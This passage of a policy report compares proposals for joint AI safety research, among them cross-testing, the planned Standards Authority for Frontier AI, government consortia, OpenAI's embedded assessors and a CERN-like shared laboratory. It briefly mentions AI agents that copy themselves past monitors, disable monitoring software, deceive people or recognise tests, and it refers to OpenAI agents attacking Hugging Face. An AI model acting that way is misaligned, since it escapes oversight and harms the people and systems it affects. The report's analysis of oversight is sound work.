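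Other joint papers produce data that companies can use. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, to generate over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The researchers hoped their work would help improve such documents, but each company decides whether to revise its own.

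### Musk's proposal for testing before release

On 14 September 2026 Elon Musk, who controls xAI, proposed that leading developers test one another's models before release. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the main Chinese companies, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) explained that each company would run its safety tests on all the others' models. Musk compared this to having competitors mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. He admitted the method would be imperfect but thought it much more likely to find problems.

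Musk also said that companies could do this quickly and that China would probably agree, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. His rivals had not accepted the idea when he proposed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has instead supported embedded assessors.

The proposal would fix the most obvious weakness of the 2025 exercise, which was that it covered only released models. It would also take far more work. With eight companies, each would have to test the models of the seven others, making 56 combinations of tester and developer, compared with two in 2025. Companies would have to repeat the tests for each major release.

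Testers would also learn where a rival's model fails, which companies normally protect as a trade secret. Ehsan adds that they could collect its answers and use them to distil a cheaper imitation. He also says that if a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, an injured customer could use that warning in court. Musk said the liability would be enormous. That liability would make companies take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason not to take part, because a company that never invites its rivals to test receives no warnings. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary. He was writing for investors and his account of the OpenAI–Anthropic deal is weak, but this argument does not depend on that account.

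Rivals are also biased testers. A company gains if a competitor's launch is delayed by a month, so it may exaggerate a fault. Two companies could also test each other leniently in the hope of quick approval for both. Eight companies would therefore need a timetable, secure access to unreleased models, and a way to decide whether a warning justifies a delay, which together make up much of a standing body.

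### Growing big science from small groups

Supporters of a bottom-up approach expect small projects to join into something larger over time, without a central founder. They call the result big science, a term the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined in 1961 for research that needs large teams, budgets and facilities. Some big science is top-down, with a government setting the goal, as in the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb. In bottom-up big science, researchers who need a telescope or particle accelerator that none of them can afford pool their resources and ask governments for money. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual example.

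The bottom-up proposal for AI safety starts with "trading zones", where groups with different training and standards work together on a shared problem without first agreeing on everything else. Each zone needs a "boundary object", which all the groups can use even though each sees it differently. The suggested object is a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use.

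Suppose a safety case assumes that a monitor will notice if an agent tries to copy itself to another computer. A small group of people from different fields could work together on that one assumption. A mathematician might study whether any monitor could be guaranteed to notice, engineers at an AI company could run the monitor on real agents, and a government specialist could decide how much evidence a regulator should require.

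Other groups would take on the remaining assumptions. Because all the groups contribute to the same safety case, they have a reason to explain their results in terms the others can follow, and together they form a larger zone. Several such zones could then combine around a broader goal, up to the whole field of AI safety. Supporters call this structure fractal because it has the same form at every scale. Once enough groups are connected, they could seek government funding and build shared facilities.

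Supporters of separate joint projects want the resources of big science without imposing one theory of how to make AI safe. They worry that a government reacting to an accident, or a few large AI companies, would otherwise choose too narrow a goal. They want universities, industry and government to take part, and look to other sciences for ideas the companies may neglect. The companies would still have to provide access to some of their data and models.

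The weakest part of the proposal is the step from many small groups to one large effort. Physicists had to pool their money because no single group could build an accelerator. Frontier developers already own the computers they need, so the pressure to pool money applies more to universities and small non-profits. Growth also brings conflict over money. In the 1990s leading physicists from another field told the US Congress that the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned giant accelerator, would take funds from their own work, and the government later cancelled it. Supporters of the proposal think top-down big science is currently more likely, and that universities are unlikely to organise across disciplines soon.

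### What separate projects lack

Separate projects can be quick. OpenAI and Anthropic went from testing to publication in about three months, while the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement took 17. The comparison favours the smaller project, though, because two companies running a single set of tests had less to settle than six companies setting up a permanent channel.

A company can join a project more easily if it is free to leave, but its partners then cannot rely on it. Voluntary testing by governments had a similar problem. For about two years, most major developers let government safety bodies examine their models before or shortly after release. Anthropic then chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. The institute is a permanent body, so permanence is not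 enough to secure access unless companies are also required to provide it.

The results of one-off projects also go out of date quickly. By the time the two reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested its newer Claude Opus 4.1. A standing programme could have run the same tests on both models. The 2025 exercise produced published findings and improved each company's own tools, but it left no jointly owned tests or staff to repeat the work. OpenAI suggested that government institutes and other independent evaluators could help standardise the testing software, which would provide some continuity without a body run by the companies.

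Disputes are harder to resolve. In the 2025 exercise each company could publish its own account, and little depended on whether they agreed. But if a test before release found that a model would help plan an attack, its developer might reply that the filters around the model would block the request, and the tester might doubt it. A court could enforce promises in a binding contract to give access or delete data, but a judge is poorly placed to decide whether a test result means that a model is too dangerous to release. The companies could instead name a technical arbitrator in the contract before testing begins. They have already accepted outside help on a smaller scale, when Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped to arrange the 2025 exercise.

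## The case for leadership from outside the companies

Research on AI safety can hurt the company that pays for it. If a study finds that a developer's monitoring software misses half the times its agents break their rules, the developer may have to delay a product, warn customers or explain itself to a regulator. Supporters of outside leadership conclude that companies should not direct research that may harm them. The companies would still supply money, models and staff, but outsiders would choose the questions and decide when to publish the results.

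The choice of topic alone can protect a company. Suppose a joint body can afford one project. Its researchers could compare several monitors on invented tasks or measure how often member companies' current monitors fail. A board of company representatives might reasonably prefer the comparison because it costs less and reveals no trade secrets, but the public would then learn nothing about the monitors in use.

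An outside director has no product to protect, and so has less reason to avoid research that could embarrass a company, but would still have to ask the companies for their logs. Outside leaders therefore need a right to information as well as independence. Under some proposals, the leader would be an independent non-profit whose board the companies do not control. Under others, it would be a government agency, with companies and outside researchers working together under public officials.

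### The 2023 proposal for an evaluation consortium

In October 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an international consortium to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Its members would be AI developers and the outside organisations that test their models. The researchers thought there were too few kinds of evaluator, and that evaluators divided their effort poorly between risks and had perverse incentives.

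When a developer hires its own evaluator, the evaluator has an incentive to be lenient, because reporting a serious fault may lose it the next contract to a more lenient competitor. A consortium could weaken this incentive by collecting fees from all the developers and assigning the evaluators to models. Evaluators' future contracts would then depend on the consortium's opinion of their work, and a developer could not replace an evaluator after a bad result.

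The consortium would also help manage responsible scaling policies, an early form of the frontier AI frameworks in which developers set out their precautions. When a test revealed a serious risk, the consortium would coordinate the response. For example, if an evaluator found that one company's model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the consortium could have evaluators run the same test on rival models within days. Each developer would then know whether it had to apply the precautions it had promised.

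The proposal is less developed on funding. Raising money is the fifth of six steps towards setting up the consortium, after consultation, further research, workshops and a final plan. Yet the source of the money would affect the consortium's independence. If developers paid a voluntary annual fee, any of them could threaten to leave after an unwelcome finding. A multi-year commitment, like the three years that the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members, would weaken that threat.

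Developers would also belong to the consortium, so its independence would depend on how much power they had inside it. Giving evaluators half the votes might not be enough if most evaluators also earned money from developers. Developers could be members without being able to choose the evaluators or block publication, but the charter would have to explicitly deny them those powers.

### Hassabis's plan for a regulator that the industry pays for

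Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, published a more detailed plan in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

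The AI companies would probably provide most of the money, since the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers release their models for anyone to download and modify. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026) also listed government representatives and winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, as board members. Hassabis mentioned neither group in his essay, and he did not say how many seats the companies would have or who would appoint the independent experts.

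The system would develop in stages:

1. The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs would voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to get round their safeguards.
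3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to foreign and open models too.
4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

The 30 days in Hassabis's essay are a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would still comply. Two days might be enough to rerun a standard set of questions, but not to investigate an odd result. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much firmer commitment.

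The body would update its tests about every quarter. At first it would develop them in consultation with the companies, but later it would build its own "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. Writing good held-out tests is safety research that the companies cannot do for themselves. But Hassabis left most other research to the companies, and the body would encourage them to fund it properly. A study of why models learn to deceive, for example, would not obviously fall within the body's remit.

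Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted stronger outside control. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he favoured a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis's body would have to earn that power by showing that its tests worked. But as Kahn pointed out, the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime for AI, and was more likely to support a body that began with voluntary tests paid for by the industry.

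Executives were quick to welcome the plan: Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Their approval makes the plan more feasible, but it is little evidence of whether the body would be strict, because they run companies that it would supervise. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis gave no date for that change and did not say who would decide that the tests had become reliable.

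### What FINRA's record suggests

Critics say FINRA is soft on the brokers who fund it. Kahn reports that US senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerage firms over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules.

SLCG Economic Consulting ran a more specific test after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors. FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year. Using public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and brokers' past employers, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, and a regulator may have innocent reasons for being slow to use a new power. But the gap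 is large, and anyone can check the public records SLCG used.

These criticisms are more worrying for AI because FINRA has advantages that a voluntary AI body would lack. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and the SEC can review its decisions. If FINRA is still too lenient, a body that companies can leave and no agency oversees would probably find it even harder to punish a large member. But FINRA's main job is to make and enforce rules. A research body does not have to fine anyone, and it can do much of its work if it can see the evidence and publish its findings.

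### From a federal plan to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

At first the Trump administration seemed interested in Hassabis's idea. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar body under the SEC and that the White House was reviewing it. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

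The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the plan three days later and credited the idea to Hassabis. The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, they now intended to launch it without government oversight, although some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

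The plan therefore lost the federal supervision that made FINRA a plausible model. SAFA's planned functions are mostly about standards, but some members of the working group thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, had too few resources, and wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests. If SAFA does this, it will need researchers, computing power and access to unreleased models, and will look much more like a joint research body.

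The working group considered these people for its senior posts, according to Asianet Newsable:

| Post | People considered | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan | Former venture capitalist and AI adviser in the Trump administration |
| Chief executive | Arati Prabhakar | Former head of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Chair | Condoleezza Rice | Former US Secretary of State |
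| Chair | David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |
| Scientific adviser | Paul Christiano | Adviser to CAISI and member of the OpenAI foundation's board |

The group had reportedly not yet approached some of the candidates, and others might no longer be under consideration. None of the candidates for chief executive or chair is known mainly as an executive of the three companies, so SAFA could have more independent leadership than the Frontier Model Forum. They would bring political experience and, between them, links to both main US parties.

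The candidates with the most relevant technical knowledge also have the closest ties to OpenAI. Christiano sits on its foundation's board, and METR is one of its embedded assessors. This may be hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. SAFA could reduce the problem by barring advisers from work on companies they are connected to. These ties matter less than who can dismiss the chief executive and set the budget. If the three founders kept those powers, even a chief executive with no ties to them would have to consider their reaction before publishing a damaging result.

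SAFA's membership is also unsettled. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. Companies could therefore be subject to tests that their competitors had designed without them.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in September that nobody disputed the need for guardrails, and that the disagreement was over "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. According to The Straits Times, he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel", which is partly a competition-law objection. Gomez has a commercial interest in keeping his larger rivals from writing the rules. But putting independent directors and open-source representatives on the board would partly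 address his complaint, and Hassabis's original plan included both.

It is also unclear whether SAFA would change anything. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The reports do not explain how SAFA would enforce its standards, and Stan notes that Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The founders could answer much of this criticism by publishing SAFA's charter, with its rules on appointments, access and publication.

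By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had opened or appointed anyone, though the companies' target extended into early 2027. Hassabis had stepped down in August from running Google's AI efforts but remained chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that he intended to spend more time on policy. That might make him a more effective advocate for the idea, but he has less direct control over what Google does.

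### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

A government can bring companies together in a body that none of them has to found or own. The US government tried this in February 2024 with the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, ran the consortium through its new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations joined at launch, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, universities, civil-society groups and local governments.

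Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard US contract for research between a federal laboratory and outside parties. A CRADA sets out what each side will contribute and who owns the results. The law allows the laboratory to provide staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, so a university that joins to study deceptive models has to find its own funding. The law also lets the government keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. A company can therefore share technical information with less fear that a competitor will obtain it through a public-records request.

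The consortium's five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), evaluations of what models can do, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. NIST drew on members' discussions and comments when writing its guidance. In July 2024, for instance, the institute published draft advice on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models, followed by a revised draft in January 2025. Such advice is voluntary, and because it appears under the government's name, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the consortium contributed.

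The consortium's size also had drawbacks. A company will hesitate to describe an unpatched flaw to more than 200 organisations, some of which compete with it or campaign against it. The consortium gave the institute a wide range of advice, but the institute secured access to major new models, before and after release, through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A government convenor can obtain both advice and access, but a large membership does not secure access by itself.

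The main weakness of government leadership is that a change of president can change the convenor's priorities, as happened in January 2025. In March, according to Wired, NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it sought and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and told it to focus more on innovation and national security. The renaming did not cancel the consortium's agreements, because they were with NIST itself.

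CAISI has continued to test models, including for hacking and biological risks, but its leadership has been unstable. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, at a time when many believed that CAISI had lost influence in disputes within the administration. The administration had removed its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people with company ties protects a public body from one kind of bias, but it also rules out many of those who understand frontier models best.

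### The UK's Alignment Project

At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, public officials distribute money that companies help to provide. The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The initial partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and other charitable and public funders. OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million, and Microsoft also joined. In February 2026 the UK government put the total at £27 million and announced the first 60 projects, across eight countries.

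Outside researchers apply for grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also receive computing power. The institute runs the selection with advice from independent experts, including Bengio. OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence the selection, but would let the fund support more of the projects that had already passed review. Its pledge was about a fifth of the total, so the fund could have continued without it.

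The Alignment Project is about three times the size of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and its staff answer to a government instead of a board of company representatives. If a researcher found that every company's preferred alignment method failed, the managers of the Alignment Project would have less to lose by renewing the researcher's grant than the managers of the Fund would.

The companies still have some indirect influence. The UK institute relies on their goodwill for early access to models, and Anthropic has declined to submit one model before release. Officials might therefore hesitate to fund research that would annoy a company whose cooperation they need. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Separating the grant-makers from the officials who negotiate access would make such hesitation less likely.

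A grant also does not entitle a researcher to examine the inside of a frontier model. Much alignment research does not need such access, because mathematicians can study whether a training method is sound in principle and others can experiment on open models. But research on how companies train and supervise their most capable systems does need it, so the Alignment Project cannot replace a body that the companies have agreed to give access for that work.

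The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the British government renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months later, so a shift in government priorities can still leave room for long-term safety research. However, a fund that depends on annual budgets and ministers' interest is never entirely secure. Multi-year grants protect researchers who already have them, but not those who planned to apply in the next round.

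### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors is a useful test of how much independence a company will accept when it writes the terms. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme announced in November includes access to models, training processes and some employees. But many safety researchers thought it fell well short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

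Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo Research said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

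These limits matter because outsiders do not always know what to ask for. Suppose an assessor examines the records of a monitor and concludes that it worked well, but an engineer knows that the team switched it off for a weekend and the records omit those two days. In an ordinary office, the assessor might hear about this over lunch or read a complaint on Slack. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer who is not on the list cannot discuss it in any detail without the company finding out, and may keep quiet.

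OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. Full access to every internal message would also expose private conversations and trade secrets, some of them unrelated to safety.

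The defence is weaker on who controls the terms. OpenAI chose the assessors and the approved employees, and it can remove confidential information from reports before the assessors publish them. Even if it uses these powers fairly, readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. An independent reviewer could make the cuts instead, or the assessors could state how many passages the company removed and why.

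Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing fails if the company simply hires auditors for a specific job. Korbak has reason to resent OpenAI, but he also knows the subject first-hand because he was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

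A joint body led by outsiders would start from a stronger position than a single assessor if its members agreed on the terms of access before work began. A company could not then offer less access than its rivals without breaking the agreement, and an assessor could ask for the missing weekend's records under a right that every member had already accepted. SAFA's planners could write such a right into its charter, but the three companies would have to grant outsiders more access than OpenAI has so far granted its own assessors.

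## The case for one shared laboratory

An outside director can plan research on the companies' models, but still needs people and computers to carry it out. Supporters of a shared laboratory want to put all of this in one institution, with its own researchers and data centre and a lasting agreement that lets its staff study the companies' models.

The main advantage of a shared laboratory is that it could run larger experiments. Some useful ones would cost hundreds of times as much as an average grant from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gives the example of training a large model in a less efficient way that makes its inner workings easier to understand. The model would perform worse than its rivals, so companies have little incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

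A shared laboratory could also bring together people who now work apart. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each currently help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable models.

A shared laboratory with no products would have no launch dates to interrupt its research. Suppose it takes nine months to find out whether a new training method stops models from hiding their mistakes. At a company, the team might have to stop work on the study after three months to test the next release. The shared laboratory could finish it, although the companies might have replaced the model it studied by then.

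A shared laboratory could also give its results to everyone. This matters most if nobody knows which developer will be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that collaboration on safety research makes it more likely that the first developer will know how to align its system with human aims. To have that effect, the results have to reach every company that might be first, including those that paid nothing.

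### A laboratory that only studies safety

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, an international effort to build an experimental fusion reactor. The co-authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Brundage among them. The Project would have a lot of computing power, strong engineers, and access to models under agreements with the leading developers. Its researchers would test models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make them more reliable, and work out how to monitor them after release.

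CERN and ITER belong to governments, but Ho and colleagues thought the AI Safety Project need not, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expected the US and British governments, AI developers and civil-society groups to start it, and hoped that many more countries would join later. They did not say how the founders would divide the cost or who would appoint the director. Their proposal therefore does not settle the dispute over whether independent scientists or a board of company representatives should run the Project.

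The Project would publish its safety findings for use anywhere in the world. Its members could jointly own other inventions with commercial value, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

### Laboratories that would also build frontier models

Hammond's plan leaves companies the least choice. The US government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, which officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee. The venture would sort AI research into three tiers:

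- Green covers low-risk work, including nearly all existing products. Companies could carry on as before.
- Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than the best of the day. Companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits, and keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) closed.
- Red covers the most dangerous experiments, which companies could run only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.

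Hammond also wants the government to train models more powerful than any company would find it profitable to build, including some that researchers expect to be dangerous. Officials would then learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. He thought several billion dollars might be enough, and noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money. But the highest estimate for training GPT-4 at the time was $200 million, and staying ahead of the companies would now cost far more than he suggested.

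Brundage would rather have companies and countries choose to join a coalition that starts small. Its members would begin by designing secure chips and data centres. They would then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more powerful systems. Once they had done this, they would combine their computing power and know-how to build AI much more intelligent than humans. Finally, they would distribute it around the world, mostly in weaker versions.

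During the safety stage, companies would attack one another's models to find flaws, and they would agree on one set of rules for when to proceed. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of the most capable models, either on site or through specially designed connections. They now mostly have to use openly released models, which lag somewhat behind the best. If the coalition stopped at this stage, it would look much like the AI Safety Project.

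Brundage worries that a laboratory with the world's most capable AI could concentrate power. He proposes keeping the models in one place but spreading control over them. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk is acceptable, and the most important decisions would need approval from a wide range of people. He would leave some decisions to randomly chosen citizens, because a member running a secret project could otherwise use its votes to slow the laboratory down while that project caught up. He has not settled the laboratory's legal form or who could sell its inventions.

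The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out the most detailed rules. The Brussels think tank published this plan in January 2025, after European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a CERN-like institution for AI. The founding members would be European states and Canada. Their representatives would sit on a board that sets strategy but stays out of daily management. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on when to build and release larger models. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no control.

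For five to seven years, each project's director would have wide freedom to hire staff and award grants. First, the director would spend three months refining the plan and defending it to the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the less sensitive research, and in-house teams would do the rest under tighter security.

The Centre for Future Generations put the laboratory's cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research on making AI understandable and reliable. If that share applied to the whole budget, it would be at least €7.5 billion, more than 200 times the size of the UK's Alignment Project. The rest would pay for building models, designing hardware and developing applications, such as software to manage power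 grids. The expected economic benefits of this work could persuade governments to fund the laboratory. Because the work could also draw money away from safety, the think tank wants a guaranteed minimum for basic research.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) explored a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the companies' separate efforts to train frontier models. Allies would contribute money, energy, researchers and parts of the chip supply chain in return for a share in the results.

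| Proposal | Owner | Funding | Direction | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Undecided; need not be governments | Joint contributions, shares undecided | Undecided | Leading researchers, some shared with companies |
| Manhattan Project for AI safety (Hammond) | Public-private venture; government owns the data centres | Mainly the US government | US officials, with advice from safety organisations | Company staff and outside scientists |
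| Coalition (Brundage) | Companies and countries | Pooled by members | Members, with public input | Experts from member companies and elsewhere |
| European "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | Member countries | Mainly the EU and governments, some from companies | National representatives set strategy; project directors run the research | In-house teams, universities and companies |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | US government, allies and companies | Shared among them | Joint, under US leadership | Drawn from companies and allied countries |

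### Why a safety laboratory might build its own models

A laboratory that builds a model can examine every stage of its training without anyone's permission. It can also run experiments that would be too risky for a company. Hammond mentions a suggestion by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, that scientists deliberately train models to behave badly and study how they fail.

Brundage's further reason is that when several companies have models of similar ability, any of them that stops to fix a problem may lose its place. A single project that was a year ahead of everyone else could spend six months fixing a serious fault and still be in front, whereas a company with a one-month lead could not.

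But the project would first have to get ahead, so the leading companies would have to join it or fall behind it. This would be difficult. The European plan sets aside €25 billion for data centres over three years, whereas Microsoft alone said it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Companies would also be reluctant to show their newest models to a laboratory that was trying to overtake them.

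Rendall and colleagues note that plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as plans to control atomic energy after the Second World War. They think collaborative safety research might succeed even if such plans fail. This is a reason to favour the AI Safety Project, which asks companies for access to their models without asking them to give up their place in the market.

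A safety laboratory could also train modest models purely for experiments. These would pose no commercial threat, and staff could study their inner workings freely. But a method that works on a modest model may fail on the most capable ones, so the laboratory would still need to test it on the companies' models.

### Whether companies would share their models

Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse the laboratory access to their models. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, use its answers to train an imitation, or learn enough about its design to build something similar. Ho and colleagues accept that access may be hard to negotiate, and suggest limiting the laboratory's membership and letting each team see only what it needs.

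They also point out that some research needs less access than it seems to. Researchers can develop safety tests by sending a model questions and reading its answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, but an older model is often enough, and companies risk less by sharing one.

This reply works for many projects, but it fails when a problem first appears in the newest models. If a new model learns to recognise when it is being tested and its predecessors could not, studying the predecessors will not reveal the problem. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that the laboratory would need to know about a model's training data and design, which companies want to keep secret. Even when companies publish what they learn, outsiders hear about it late.

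The laboratory could offer companies benefits in return. Brundage suggests, as one option, that companies share a highly secure data centre but keep separate chips inside it, with the government supplying the power and physical security. A company that already trained its models there could let the laboratory's staff study them without sending the weights anywhere else. Belfield would use access to advanced chips as a further incentive.

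Otherwise, a government could make access compulsory, as Hammond proposes. Chatham House notes that aerospace companies already have to share some information for safety reasons. Compulsion would overcome a refusal, but it cannot make engineers volunteer what they know, and a company that resents the laboratory may share only what it must. The government would also have to be willing to confront its leading AI companies.

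### Where the researchers would come from

Many of the people who could staff the laboratory already work on safety at AI companies. Suppose one of them discovers that a model can disable the software that monitors it. Inside the company, she can talk to the engineers that afternoon and perhaps stop a release. At the shared laboratory, she would have to write to the company and hope that somebody acted. She would also be less likely to discover the problem, because she would no longer see how the company builds and uses its models.

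Ho and colleagues suggest that company researchers hold posts at both their company and the Project, or advise the Project part-time. The researcher in the example could then develop her test at the laboratory and use it on her employer's next model. However, she might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed the company paying half her salary, so the laboratory would need enough full-time staff to publish such findings without her.

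The laboratory might also attract people who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Chatham House sees it as an alternative for academics and students who want access to large computers but do not want to join a technology company. If most of the staff came from universities, the companies would lose few people to it. However, the companies might still cut their own safety teams once the laboratory was doing the research.

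Recruitment could be slow, especially for a public body. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing organisation, had only 36 staff in 2023 and struggled to find specialists. The Centre for Future Generations blames some of EuroHPC's difficulties on rules it chose for itself, and says a new laboratory would need to be free to pay competitive salaries. Even then, the best people may prefer to work where the most capable models are, and a laboratory that only studied safety would not have those models.

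### Results that also make models more capable

Some safety research will help companies build more powerful AI. For example, a team studying why agents lose track of their instructions might find a way to keep them on task for longer. This would make the agents more reliable, but also more useful to criminals. If the laboratory published the method, every developer could use it, including those with weak safeguards.

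The AI Safety Project would publish safety findings and treat commercially valuable inventions separately. In this example the safety finding is also the valuable invention, so someone would have to decide which rule applied. Brundage would consider dividing technical secrets among teams so that no single leak revealed everything. He admits that too much secrecy could prevent outsiders from trusting the project.

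Under the European plan, the laboratory would restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. At first it would release them for anyone to download. When that became too risky, it would license them to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only through a controlled service. Research findings are harder to control this way because the laboratory cannot take them back once it has published them. The more its staff discovered about the most powerful models, the less they could safely publish, which would weaken one of the main arguments for a shared laboratory.

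### One laboratory and many methods

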